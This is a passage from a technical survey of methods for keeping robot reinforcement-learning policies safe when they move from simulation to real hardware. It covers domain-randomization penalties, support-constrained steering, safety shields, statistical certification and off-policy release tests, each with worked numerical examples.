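They tested the guides in simulation only, using 64 combinations of mass and friction that ranged from half to one and a half times the training values. In the simplest environment, where the budget was 5, a guide trained without noise had an expected cost of 805 under its worst combination. Giving random noise a weight of 0.29 cut this to about 3. In the most complicated environment, where the budget was 25, the worst expected cost was 537 without noise, 90 with a weight of 0.12, and 859 with a weight of 0.29. They caution that these results come from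 a single batch of guides and do not establish a trend. But the results don't support assuming that more noise always means a larger margin.

A robust guide may not be a good teacher. One guide handled every combination of mass and friction well on its own, but its student did very badly in the worst of them. Another robust guide, however, kept its student's excess cost near zero from the start, when the robot was 50 percent heavier and friction was half the usual level.

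### Charging for disagreement between simulators

SPiDR keeps the average constraint of plain domain randomization but adds an extra cost, called a pessimism penalty, wherever the randomized simulators make different predictions. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a set of simulators with random parameters. For each one, draw n more to serve as an ensemble, which is a group of models that all predict the same thing.
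2. Run the policy in each of the main simulators and record its states, actions, rewards and costs.
3. At every step, give the current state and action to each member of the ensemble and let it predict the next state.
4. Calculate the variance of those predictions for each coordinate of the state, and add the variances together. Multiply the total, v(s, a), by a constant λ and add the result to the recorded cost.
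5. Pass the recorded runs to any standard algorithm for solving CMDPs, with the budget unchanged.

The cost that the algorithm sees is therefore

**penalized cost = c(s, a) + λ × v(s, a)**

Suppose half the ensemble predicts that a car will move 0.5 metres forward in the next step, and the other half predicts 0.6 metres. The variance is 0.0025. With λ = 45, the value As and colleagues chose for their real race car, the penalty is about 0.11. The car's ordinary cost for leaving its permitted area is 1, so nine such steps would count about as much as one step out of bounds. If the simulator measured position in centimetres, the variance would be 10,000 times as large, and λ would have to be correspondingly smaller.

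In a simulated task with a pole on a cart, the penalty was highest for strong pushes when the pole was nearly upright. In that position, a small difference in motor strength can determine which way the pole falls. The penalty encourages a policy to avoid such situations, or at least to act gently in them.

A simpler way to add a margin is to train with a lower budget. On the real race car, As and colleagues found that this reduced the cost but did not bring it within the original budget, even when they trained with a budget of zero. They argue that lowering the budget is like applying the same penalty everywhere, including in situations that the simulator predicts well. SPiDR can instead concentrate the penalty where the predictions differ.

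### How SPiDR performed

The race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and the Unitree Go1 had to follow walking commands while keeping its joints away from their limits. In tests by As and colleagues, each policy ran five trials on the car or ten on the Go1. SPiDR's average cost was within budget on both machines. Policies trained with plain domain randomization exceeded the budget on both, even though they had met it in simulation.

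The extra caution did not reduce reward much in these tests. On the car, SPiDR got more reward than plain domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to hardware. The team repeated the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm, and again, only SPiDR stayed within the budget on the robot.

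They also tried RAMU on the Go1. It followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8 percent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. This is weak evidence about whether a risk measure is better or worse than a variance penalty, because they ran RAMU with default settings and without domain randomization. They think the missing randomization is the main reason it fell, and suggest that combining RAMU with randomization might work better.

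In sim-to-sim tests on six tasks, SPiDR met the budget every time, while plain domain randomization and training in a single simulator failed every time. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks from a standard robot-control benchmark. On the race car, where the test simulator used more detailed equations of motion, only SPiDR met the budget.

On the three tasks where the team varied the ensemble's size, eight or more members were enough to keep the cost within budget, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

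These tests were hard because in most of them the ensemble didn't cover some of the errors. For example, every training simulator had the same pole length, and the test simulators had different ones. The penalty still helped, perhaps because situations that are sensitive to motor strength also tend to be sensitive to pole length. If so, SPiDR can protect against some errors that the engineers never thought to randomize, but only when those errors matter in the same situations as the modelled ones.

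### What the safety guarantee assumes

As and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a large enough penalty is safe in the real world. The penalty must be at least as large as the error allowance in Lemma 4.1, calculated from the mismatch of the randomized simulator furthest from reality. The policy's penalized cost in simulation is then at least as high as its real cost, so if the penalized cost is within budget, the real cost is too.

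Calculating that penalty would take real data, so SPiDR uses λv in its place, and the proof applies only if λv is at least as large as the penalty it replaces. To justify the substitution, they prove a second theorem. With high probability, the largest mismatch between a randomized simulator and reality is at most

**C₁v + C₂ε + terms that shrink as the ensemble grows**

C₁ and C₂ are positive numbers, and ε limits how far the real world and each simulator may be from the blend of all the randomized simulators. A larger ensemble does not reduce C₂ε, and SPiDR does not add a separate penalty for it. The theorem also assumes that the ensemble's predictions differ by at least a minimum amount, so a large enough λ could cover this term as well. But how large λ must be depends on how wrong the simulators are, which is unknown.

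The theorem also doesn't cover the kind of error that caused the most trouble in Yu and colleagues' barrier example. Its distance measure makes ε infinite if something can happen in the real world that never happens in any randomized simulator. If every simulator omits the barrier, they all predict that the arm will pass through it. Their predictions may agree almost perfectly, in which case SPiDR adds only a small penalty for the most dangerous movement available.

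The variance can also be high when the simulators agree. If an action leads to one of two places by chance, the sampled predictions will differ even if every simulator has exactly the right probabilities. SPiDR may therefore penalize an action merely for being unpredictable. This problem doesn't arise when each simulator is deterministic.

The method therefore depends heavily on the choice of λ. As and colleagues recommend measuring the typical size of v in simulation and choosing values of λ that make the penalty roughly as large as the ordinary cost. They then test policies on the real robot, starting with the largest λ and reducing it until the real cost is close to the budget. If the first value is large enough, the first deployment is safe and the later ones recover some of the lost performance. But an engineer can't know that it is large enough without prior knowledge of the simulator's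 accuracy.

Given this procedure, the hardware results are good evidence that some λ worked on each machine, but weaker evidence that an engineer could have picked it without trying it on the robot. A good value for one task also doesn't carry over to another, since 0.6 was enough in a simulated pole-balancing task and the race car used 45. Tangri and Calliess also had to tune SPiDR's penalty for each environment when they compared it with their own release test, Dejavu, on three simulated transfer problems. SPiDR then stayed safe on all three but earned less reward than Dejavu.

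### The penalty in the three-state example

The three-state example shows how narrow the right range for λ can be. The figures below are a new calculation, because As and colleagues use the example only to show how plain domain randomization fails.

With a large ensemble, the simulated chances of reaching the busy state give variances of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the bold action and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the mild one. SPiDR adds the penalty once, at the start, because nothing after that is uncertain. The penalized costs are 5.4 + 0.24λ for the bold action and 4.5 + 0.25λ for the mild one, and the budget is 5.4.

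Any λ above zero rules out always choosing the bold action. But a policy can still choose randomly between the two actions, and training will lead it to choose the bold one as often as the budget allows, because that action earns more reward.

| λ | How often the policy chooses the bold action | Real cost (budget 5.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 6.06 |
| 2 | 45% | 5.81 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.56 |
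| 3.6 | 0% | 5.40 |
| 4 | No policy meets the penalized budget | – |

Only λ = 3.6 produces a safe policy. With a smaller value, the policy still sometimes takes the bold action, and its real cost exceeds the budget. With a larger value, even the mild action exceeds the penalized budget, although it is safe in reality.

The value 3.6 works because it makes the penalty on the mild action 0.9, exactly the error allowance from Lemma 4.1. No one could have found this value from the ensemble, because all the simulators in the example are identical and give the same probabilities. The variance comes entirely from chance, and it is even slightly higher for the safe action than for the unsafe one.

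A robust CMDP would be just as sensitive here to how much error the engineer allowed for. If the engineer assumed that the real probability of the busy state could be up to 0.1 higher than in simulation, training would correctly choose the mild action. If the engineer allowed for a difference of up to 0.11, the mild action's worst-case cost would be 5.49 and no policy would satisfy the constraint.

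The example is extreme because the mild action's real cost equals the budget. With a budget of 6, any λ from about 3.7 to 6 would give a safe policy. An engineer has more room for error in λ when a useful policy stays well below the limit, but the margin has to be almost exactly right when every useful policy is close to it.

### Too much margin

If the robot has a harmless option, an excessive penalty makes it too cautious. Suppose the three-state robot, with its original budget of 5.4, gets a third action that always leads to the quiet state, with no reward, no cost and no variance. Training now mixes this action with the bold one, because the bold action earns more reward per unit of penalized cost than the mild one. At λ = 3.75, the robot acts boldly in six runs out of seven, and its real cost and real reward are both 5.4. At λ = 10, it acts boldly in 69 percent of runs and earns 4.4.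 At λ = 22.5, it acts boldly in half and earns 3.15. All three policies are safe, but the last earns over 40 percent less reward than the robot could have earned safely.

As and colleagues acknowledge that a penalized policy may avoid places that offer high reward and are safe in reality, because the simulators' predictions there are uncertain. In their simulated pole-balancing task, a single λ kept the cost within budget for every range of motor strength they tried, but the policy lost some reward. Their theorem does not limit how much reward a policy may lose, since the loss depends on where the reward is.

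If every option carries some risk, too large a safety margin can rule out every policy. A robot on a narrow ledge, for instance, may face some risk whether it walks or stands still. As and colleagues assume that at least one policy meets the penalized budget. If none does, they say, engineers must improve the simulator or use safe learning methods on the real system. Zubia and colleagues would still use the most cautious policy that training can find, because they expect it to reduce violations even without a guarantee.

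Many training algorithms return a policy even when the problem has no solution, so an engineer has to check the policy's penalized cost after training. A policy that fails this check may still be safe. At λ = 4, the mild action in the original example exceeds the penalized budget by 0.1, but its real cost is exactly what the budget allows.

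## Restricting what the deployed policy can do

A safety margin built in during training may be too small, so engineers can also limit what the deployed policy can do. They can restrict it to actions that a policy learned from real-world data could produce, or they can let it propose any action and replace those that look dangerous.

### Steering a policy learned from real demonstrations

In the robot-hand experiments described earlier, unconstrained training in simulation made the original policies worse on the real robot. Yu and colleagues ran those experiments to test SCORE, a method that keeps the original policy fixed and changes how the robot uses it.

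The team trained the original policy, a generative model, on recordings of human demonstrations. Operators wearing a headset guided the real arm and hand through each task between 90 and 170 times. This demonstration policy takes an observation o and a random noise vector z and outputs an action a = π(o, z), much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. In the same situation, one value of z might lead the hand to grasp a bottle by the neck and another to grasp it round the middle.

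The team then freezes the demonstration policy and trains a steering policy in simulation to choose z, which would otherwise be random. The steering policy has no other influence on the robot, so every action is still one that the demonstration policy could have produced in that situation. This is a support constraint, because a policy's support is the set of actions it might take. On the real robot, the two policies run together ten times a second.

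The full version of SCORE loosens the constraint slightly by having the steering policy also output a small correction, called a residual, which the robot adds to the action. This lets a fingertip reach a spot that the demonstrations never quite reached, which helps with precise work such as sliding a finger under a credit card. The robot can also leave the support by as much as the residual allows.

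### Staying within the data or staying close to it

A more common way to tie a policy to real data is to penalize it for differing from the demonstration policy. The two approaches can favour quite different behaviour. Suppose demonstrators put a plate in a rack slowly in 95 percent of demonstrations and quickly in 5 percent, and both ways work. Under a support constraint, the new policy may choose the quick way every time.

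A distance penalty discourages that change. Yu and colleagues note that the usual penalty, which rewards a policy for imitating the demonstrations, corresponds to the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence. By this measure, a policy that reverses the proportions, acting quickly 95 percent of the time, is at a distance of 2.65 from the demonstrations. A policy that keeps the original proportions but spends a tenth of its time on an action nobody demonstrated is at a distance of only 0.11. The penalty therefore discourages a harmless improvement much more than it does an untested action.

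The team saw both problems on the real robot when they varied the strength of such a penalty. The demonstration policy succeeded in 30 percent of trials at pinching and lifting a cube. With a weak penalty, the trained policy learned a dangerous strategy far from the demonstrations. With a very strong one, it kept its original faults. The best intermediate strength raised success to 60 percent, while SCORE reached 100 percent. The policy that damaged the robot's little finger on the table was also trained with a distance penalty.

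Another alternative keeps the demonstration policy's random choices and learns only small corrections to them. These corrections can make a movement more precise, but they can't switch the policy from a slow strategy to a fast one. The table gives average success over all eight tasks.

| Training in simulation | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| None (demonstration policy) | 1.8% | 37.8% |
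| No constraint | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Distance penalty | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Small corrections only | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Support constraint only | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| Support constraint and small corrections (SCORE) | 76.2% | 89.9% |

Success in simulation poorly predicted which kind of training would work on the robot. The five trained methods differed by at most 15 percentage points in simulation but by as much as 72 on the robot. Adding corrections to the support constraint made no difference in simulation, but it produced 14 more successes in 121 real trials. SCORE finished the tasks in 36.8 percent fewer steps than the demonstration policy, compared with 19 percent fewer for small corrections alone.

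SCORE cannot add a skill that the data lacks. When the team tried to steer a cup-grasping policy towards pinching a carrot, the attempt failed because the policy had never learned to pinch. Another test compared two equally large sets of cube demonstrations. One contained extra clean grasps, and in the other the operators deliberately missed or dropped the cube and then recovered. The recoveries did not improve the demonstration policy itself, but success with steering rose from 40 to 100 percent.

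### Why demonstrated actions can still be unsafe

That result is a reason to record failures, so a good demonstration policy's support may include some of them. The theory behind SCORE does not exclude harm either. Yu and colleagues call a state and action realizable if some policy could reach that state in the real world and take that action there. This definition rules out an arm passing through a solid barrier but still allows the arm to hit it.

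Under their theorem, the steered policy will earn at least as much real reward as any other policy within the support. The theorem assumes that the simulator ranks realizable policies in the right order, and that using demonstrated actions in new proportions never leads to something impossible. It does not include a cost or budget.

A support constraint can make a rare harm common. Suppose one demonstrated pour in a hundred is fast and splashes hot water on the operator. If the simulator leaves out splashing and rewards speed, the steering policy may learn to pour fast every time. Every pour would still be within the support, but the operator would be scalded each time instead of once in a hundred pours. A distance penalty would discourage that change, so a support constraint offers less protection in exchange for more room to improve.

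The support can also be wider than it sounds, because the noise z that the demonstration policy normally receives follows a bell curve, which has no upper or lower limit. A steering policy could in principle choose a value that the demonstration policy would almost never draw. The model had little training on such values, so its output may resemble nothing in the recordings. In practice, the protection comes from keeping z within a plausible range.

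### Replacing an action that looks dangerous

A shield instead checks each action just before the robot takes it. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, review one widely used kind. The engineer writes a function h that is positive when the robot is safe, such as its distance from a wall in metres. The shield then prevents h from shrinking faster than some multiple of its current value. With a multiple of 2 per second, the robot may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second from a metre away, but only 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres away. If the policy's action would break this rule, the shield substitutes the closest action that obeys it.

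A robot that always obeyed this rule would never reach the wall. But to apply the rule, the shield has to predict how each action will change h, using a model of the robot and its surroundings. Guerrier and colleagues note that the guarantee weakens when the model is uncertain, and that a suitable h is hard to write for many applications. Researchers therefore often train the shield from experience, usually in simulation.

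Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, described an early shield of this kind for a four-legged robot that uses a camera to walk to a target across a furnished room. The robot has a performance policy, which learns to reach the target and walks at 0.5 to 1 metre per second, and a backup policy, which learns only to keep away from obstacles and walks at 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second.

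A learned safety value decides which of them controls the robot. It predicts the closest the robot will ever come to an obstacle if it takes the proposed action now and follows the backup policy afterwards. If that distance is smaller than a chosen margin, the backup policy's action replaces the proposed one. Leaving out discounting, and reversing the paper's signs so that larger values are safer, the value V satisfies

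**V(o, a) = the smaller of the clearance now and the best V available at the next step**

V depends only on the worst moment of a run, unlike the total cost in a CMDP. It also lets the robot learn from near misses, because passing a chair at 5 centimetres gives a lower value than passing it at 50. During the second stage of training, Hsu and colleagues' shield led to 4 to 77 percent fewer collisions, depending on the setting, than earlier shields that learned only from whether a collision happened.

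### What the laboratory stage can guarantee

Hsu and colleagues put that second stage, which they call the Lab, between the first simulator and the real world. In the first stage, both policies train in 500 randomly furnished rooms, where collisions do not matter. The Lab has more realistic rooms and is meant to resemble a company's test track or warehouse. There, the shield is always on, and training only adjusts how often the performance policy uses each of its styles of getting around obstacles.

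The Lab also provides a statistical bound. Let P₀ be the mix of styles before the Lab, P the mix afterwards, and N the number of Lab rooms. With probability at least 1 − δ,

**score in new rooms ≥ average score in the Lab rooms − √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]**

The score can be the share of runs without a collision, or the share that reach the target safely. The KL term measures how much Lab training changed the mix. Larger changes weaken the bound because the policy may fit those rooms too closely. With δ = 0.01, even if the mix doesn't change, the guaranteed score is 0.07 below the measured score with 1,000 rooms and 0.20 below it with 100. Few research groups could furnish hundreds of real rooms, so Hsu and colleagues simulated the Lab as well.

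A slightly tighter form of the bound guaranteed that at least 70.8 percent of runs would be collision-free. The robot avoided collisions in 79.4 percent of runs in new simulated rooms and in 26 of 30 runs in real ones. A version without the shield avoided them in 13 of 30.

The bound covers new rooms of the same kind as the Lab rooms, on average, and assumes that nothing else changes between the Lab and the real world. Because the Lab was a simulator, the bound leaves out the reality gap and does not measure how much safety the robot loses when it moves from simulation to real rooms. The evidence on that loss comes from the 30 real runs, which are encouraging, although the team picked ten locations that resembled the Lab rooms. Even if the bound's assumption held, it would allow a collision in nearly three runs out of ten.

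The real runs also showed that a shield can be too cautious. In one room it kept turning the robot away from the centre, and all three attempts ran out of time. When the team halved the margin, the robot could reach the target. A large margin can also be dangerous. In one simulated room, the backup policy steered the robot away from a target close to furniture, brought it up against a wall and failed to get it out. The robot could not stop, because its lowest speed was 0.2 metres per second.

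### Going back instead of steering away

A newer design, *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), avoids the need for a skilled backup policy by returning the robot to a position it has already been in. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. SafeLoop leaves that model unchanged and adds two parts.

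The first is a risk predictor. It estimates how likely a hazard is in the near future and how soon it would happen, with separate estimates for the robot's body and for the objects around it. Body hazards include collisions and getting stuck, and object hazards include dropping something or knocking it over. The second part is a decider, which reads these estimates about once a second and chooses one of three options:

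1. Let the policy continue.
2. Save the arm's current position as a safe waypoint.
3. Stop the policy and move the arm back to a saved waypoint along a path checked for collisions.

After going back, SafeLoop asks the policy for a new action. These models choose partly at random, so the second attempt may go differently.

Lou and colleagues tested this on 24 simulated tasks, with 16 runs of each. With one of the models, body hazards fell from 20.8 to 5.2 percent of runs and object hazards fell from 30.2 to 6.8 percent, while success stayed at about 59 percent. Generating a different action without moving the arm back left body hazards at 16.6 percent, perhaps because an arm already wedged against something has few good moves. Stopping permanently at the first sign of danger reduced success almost to zero.

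The real-robot tests consisted of 25 trials each of folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer. Hazards fell by about 78 percent on average, and success rates did not drop. The decider came straight from simulation, but the team retrained the risk predictor on labelled images from the real robot. The result therefore supports using a shield trained partly on real data, but doesn't show that one trained only in simulation would do as well.

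A "safe waypoint" is a position that SafeLoop saved when the predicted risk was below a threshold. Lou and colleagues say that this is not a formal certificate. Returning to a waypoint restores only the arm, so it cannot undo damage such as a broken cup. The decider makes one decision a second, so an arm moving at 30 centimetres per second can travel 30 centimetres before the decider can react. The method suits machines that can pause and retrace their movements. A robot in mid-jump cannot do this and a car in traffic rarely can, so cars need different fallback manoeuvres.

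### How closely the robot follows its commands

Shields and steering policies usually output commands such as a joint position or a tilt angle, and a separate low-level controller drives the motors to carry them out. Simulators often simplify this step. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) works out how much safety the robot loses when the low-level controller is imperfect.

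Their example is a drone that moves sideways by tilting. The policy trains on a simplified model in which the drone takes on any commanded tilt at once. On the full system the tilt lags behind the command, and the difference between them is the tracking error. If the policy has a probability of at most δ of leaving the safe area in the simplified model, then on the full system

**probability of staying safe ≥ 1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD) / (1 − α)**

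Here e₀ is the initial tracking error and D is the total amount by which the command changes during the flight. A fraction α of the error persists from one step to the next, and each degree of change in the command adds β degrees of new error. L is the most that one degree of error can change the probabilities of where the drone goes next.

For example, suppose δ = 0.025, L = 0.01, α = β = 0.5 and there is no initial error. A drone that tilts 10 degrees and levels out again has D = 20, and its probability of staying safe is at least 0.775. With a slower controller, for which α is 0.8, the guarantee falls to 0.475. If the first drone makes the same manoeuvre five times, D is 100 and the formula gives no guarantee.

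Engineers can act on this by measuring tracking error on the real machine, without flying it near anything dangerous, and by improving the controller, limiting how fast commands change or training with a smaller δ. But the guarantee is likely to be useful only for short flights or very accurate controllers, because D keeps growing. The theorem also assumes that the simplified model is exactly right whenever the tilt matches the command, so it covers delays in the controller but not wind or a wall missing from the model.

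Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated drone with different controller settings, using 100 starting points for each. The drone left the safe area only with slow, poorly damped controllers, which also had the largest tracking errors. This supports the general trend more than the formula, because the formula needs some randomness in the drone's motion, so that a tiny tilt error only slightly changes the probabilities of where it goes next. The test drone's equations have no randomness, so any error certainly leads to a different place, and no finite L would be large enough.

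### When the shield has the same errors as the policy

A shield built from a simulator inherits the simulator's errors. If the simulator omits a barrier, as in Yu and colleagues' example, the shield will predict that the way is clear. Training the policy in that simulator with the shield on will not expose the mistake, because the barrier is missing there too.

The same thing can happen when a value in the simulator is wrong. Suppose a wheeled robot travels at 2 metres per second and its shield brakes 60 centimetres from an obstacle. With the simulator's friction coefficient of 0.5, the robot stops in about 41 centimetres. On a real floor with a coefficient of 0.2, it needs 102 centimetres, so it hits the obstacle even though the shield worked as designed. Kim and colleagues warn that a robot can still do its task well after transfer while its safety interventions come too late.

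One response is to build the shield for a range of possible dynamics. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate from samples how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, and put an interval around every estimate. Their shield allows only choices that keep the probability of breaking a safety rule within a set limit, even if every true probability is at the worst point in its interval.

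The intervals matter most when data are scarce. If a robot has tried an action 100 times without falling, a simple estimate of the risk is zero, but a 95 percent interval extends to 3.6 percent. In three simple simulated environments, including a version of Pac-Man, shields based on simple estimates often missed the required level of safety when they had small or moderate amounts of data, while the robust shields met it. The robust shields earned less reward at first, and with very little data the intervals were sometimes too wide to build a shield.

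The guarantee holds only if the samples come from the system the shield will protect. In these experiments they did, because the policy trained and ran in the same simulated environment that supplied the samples. If the samples came from a simulator with the wrong friction, collecting more of them would narrow the intervals around the wrong values. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also point out that no number of samples can prove an outcome impossible unless the engineer assumes a minimum probability for every possible outcome.

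Another approach is to disturb the robot while the shield is learning, in the hope that a shield that can handle disturbances will also handle the reality gap. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes such a shield for the four-legged Unitree Go2. It adjusts the actions of an ordinary walking policy so that the robot can jump a 25-centimetre gap, land safely and stay safe afterwards. The real robot also made the jump. In simulation, a shield that only avoided danger rarely got the robot across. As with noise added to a policy's training, the protection depends on whether the disturbances resemble the real errors.

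Engineers can also measure how much a shield helps on the real machine. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand in simulation to turn and move objects, then trained a shield that corrects the hand's movements to stop it dropping them. They tested the real hand for 13.3 hours on 4,800 target positions. When a motion-capture system tracked the object, the shield cut drops from 16 to 4, but the share of targets reached fell from 95.2 to 91.5 percent. When the hand relied on a single wrist camera, the shield cut drops from 88 to 46. They acknowledge that learned shields like theirs lack formal guarantees, but these counts come from the real hand, so they do not depend on the simulator's accuracy.

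Some restrictions rely very little on a simulator. If the wheeled robot had a speed cap of 0.6 metres per second, like the one on ANYmal, it would need only about 9 centimetres to stop on the slippery floor, so braking at 60 centimetres would leave plenty of room. However, the robot would take more than three times as long to travel the same distance.

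## Deciding whether a candidate policy may be released

Training margins and run-time restrictions both depend on an estimate of how wrong the simulator is. Before a new policy replaces the one on the robot, engineers can also test it by trying it on hardware, running it thousands of times in a simulator, or estimating what it would do from recordings of the old policy.

### What a clean hardware trial proves

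Suppose a robot crosses a room ten times without hitting anything. If its true chance of a collision were 26 percent per crossing, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of ten clean crossings. At 95 percent confidence, ten clean trials therefore rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent. After n independent trials with no failures, the highest failure rate that remains plausible is

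**1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n**

*Physical AI* puts the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate at 13.9 percent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 percent after 50. Getting the bound below 1 percent takes 299 clean trials, or 473 trials if there is one failure and 628 if there are two. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating finished policies, applies a looser standard and needs only about 45 clean episodes to show with 90 percent confidence that a policy fails less than 5 percent of the time.

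A failure rate just under 1 percent is still high for a machine that works all day. At that rate, a fleet that makes 1,000 crossings a day could pass a test that requires 300 clean trials and then have nearly ten collisions a day.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the robot's future work. If 5 percent of a company's floors are icy and engineers test the robot 30 times on each of ten randomly chosen floors, there is a 60 percent chance that none of the ten is icy. The robot could then pass all 300 trials without being tested on ice. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, and that these bounds do not cover a change in conditions.

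Simulation can reduce the number of real trials somewhat. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a method that runs the policy in a few randomly chosen situations, both on the robot and in simulation, and uses the average difference between the results to correct those of a much larger number of simulated runs. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, pairing real and simulated trials reduces the number of hardware trials by up to a quarter when their results are closely correlated, but not at all when they are unrelated. For rare accidents the correlation is hard to establish, because 50 pairs of trials may not include any accidents.

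Hardware trials have a more basic drawback. To find out whether the candidate is safe, someone has to run it.

### Certifying a policy inside a simulator

A simulator can supply the hundreds or thousands of trials that hardware cannot. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) applies this approach to Cartpole, a cart on a rail that balances an upright pole, and to a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Each policy comes with a safe operating region, a set of starting states from which it should obey every safety limit. One limit for the Cartpole policy is that the cart must stay within 35 centimetres of the centre of the rail.

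The procedure grows the region and the policy together:

1. Build a small starting region from an approximate linear model of the machine. The region is an ellipsoid, with one axis for each dimension of the state.
2. Train the policy on a set of scenarios. A scenario is a starting state from the region plus a sequence of random disturbances.
3. Draw fresh scenarios at random and check that the policy obeys the limits and earns a minimum reward in all of them.
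4. If the policy fails in any scenario, add that scenario to the training set, retrain, and start the check again from the beginning.
5. Once the policy passes, stretch the region along one axis and repeat. If no policy passes for the larger region, restore the last one that did and stop stretching that axis.

The process ends when no axis can grow further. The certificate for the final policy gives 99 percent confidence that the policy fails in at most 1 percent of scenarios from its region.

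One check at this standard requires 459 scenarios without a failure. But the procedure may run the check dozens of times, and each attempt gives a bad policy another opportunity to pass by chance. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) in practice uses enough scenarios to offset this, because a policy must pass well over 1,000 in a row. A policy that fails in 1 percent of scenarios would do that less than once in 20,000 attempts, so even 200 attempts would keep the total chance of wrongly passing a bad policy below 1 percent.

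The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the starting region for Cartpole and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. The quadrotor's state has 12 dimensions and Cartpole's has four, so if the figures are volumes, both regions grew by about 57 percent per axis on average.

Four rival policies, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with domain randomization, all failed the check. Even in the small starting regions, they broke a limit in 2.6 to 13.7 percent of Cartpole scenarios and 5.3 to 47.6 percent of quadrotor scenarios. The comparison was unequal because the certified quadrotor policies took 14 to 32 hours to train on 1,000 processor cores, while the rivals took about 10 hours on one core.

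### When a certified policy meets the real machine

Curcio and colleagues then ran the certified policies on a real cart and a real quadrotor. The policies trained with random noise in their sensors and motors performed best. On the cart, such a policy settled within 58 to 86 control steps, even with a powerful fan blowing at it, while a conventional linear controller usually took more than 900. On the quadrotor, the noise-trained policy tracked its course with the lowest error, with and without the fan, while the linear controller failed when the fan was on.

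These are good results, but the team measured the machines' speed and accuracy, and did too few runs to estimate a failure rate. They also flew only policies with some kind of certificate, so the experiment can't show how much worse an uncertified policy would have done.

Some certified policies failed. Policies from the first stage of training had passed the check for the small starting region, but one could not balance the pole, and neither of the first-stage quadrotor policies completed the course in a second, more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues concluded that the size of the certified region is a useful sign of whether a policy is ready for the real world.

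*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, casts doubt on that conclusion. The team trained very small neural networks for the same two machines. Some networks controlled the quadrotor directly, and others only added corrections to a fixed linear controller. In simulation the second design looked better. All ten of its quadrotor policies passed the check, compared with seven of ten for the direct design, and its certified regions were larger on average. The team then flew the best policy of each kind at each of two control speeds. At both speeds, the direct policies completed the course and the policies built on the linear controller crashed.

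Cao and colleagues blame the linear controller, which was derived from an approximate model of the quadrotor and performed badly when the real quadrotor behaved differently. In a simulator that closely matched the model, the same design had outperformed the direct one. They acknowledge that whether the certificates hold in the real world depends on how accurate the simulator is.

A certified policy can still fail on a real quadrotor because the certificate only limits the share of *simulated* scenarios in which the policy fails. The simulated disturbances were random noise that averages out to zero. A real quadrotor whose motors are always weaker than the model's matches none of those scenarios, however many the team checks. The check is still worth running, because a policy that fails in its own simulator shouldn't be run on a robot, and finding that out takes only computer time.

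### Testing a candidate on the baseline's recordings

Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, avoids both problems. It tests the candidate on real recordings of the baseline policy, so the result does not depend on the simulator, and the candidate does not act until it passes.

The baseline will sometimes have done what the candidate would do, so its records can be used to estimate the candidate's safety without running it. Suppose a delivery robot's baseline takes a doorway quickly in 200 of 1,000 recorded passes and slowly in the other 800. It bumps the frame in 20 of the quick passes and 8 of the slow ones, so its overall bump rate is 2.8 percent. The candidate would go quickly 40 percent of the time, compared with the baseline's 20 percent, so each quick pass gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 and each slow pass gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The candidate's estimated bump rate is (20 ×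 2 + 8 × 0.75) / 1,000 = 4.6 percent.

This technique is called importance sampling. For a task with many steps, the weight at each step is the product of all the ratios so far:

**weight at step t = product, over steps 0 to t, of (candidate's probability of the recorded action / baseline's probability of it)**

The probability of a recorded run depends on the policy's choices and on how the world responded to them. The world would have responded to the same actions in the same way whichever policy chose them, so the physics drops out of the calculation and Dejavu needs no model of friction, motors or pedestrians. It multiplies each step's cost by the weight and the usual discount, then adds up the results to get one estimate of the candidate's cost from each recording.

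Using old recordings to test a policy before release goes back at least to *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). Its method, HCPI, uses a fifth of the recordings to choose a candidate and the rest to test it once. The split matters because a candidate chosen for doing well on certain recordings tends to look better on them than it is, just like the best of 1,000 policies in a simulator.

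HCPI's most rigorous version makes no doubtful statistical assumptions, but it is very cautious. When Thomas and colleagues tested its bound on artificial data, it made no errors in 100,000 trials, although they had allowed a 5 percent error rate. The bound therefore requires more data than a 5 percent error rate calls for.

### Why the candidate has to stay close to the baseline

Weights multiply with each action, so they can grow very quickly. If the candidate is twice as likely as the baseline to take each of ten recorded actions, the weight after the tenth is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. That recording then counts as much as about a thousand recordings with a weight of 1, and the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the data include such a recording.

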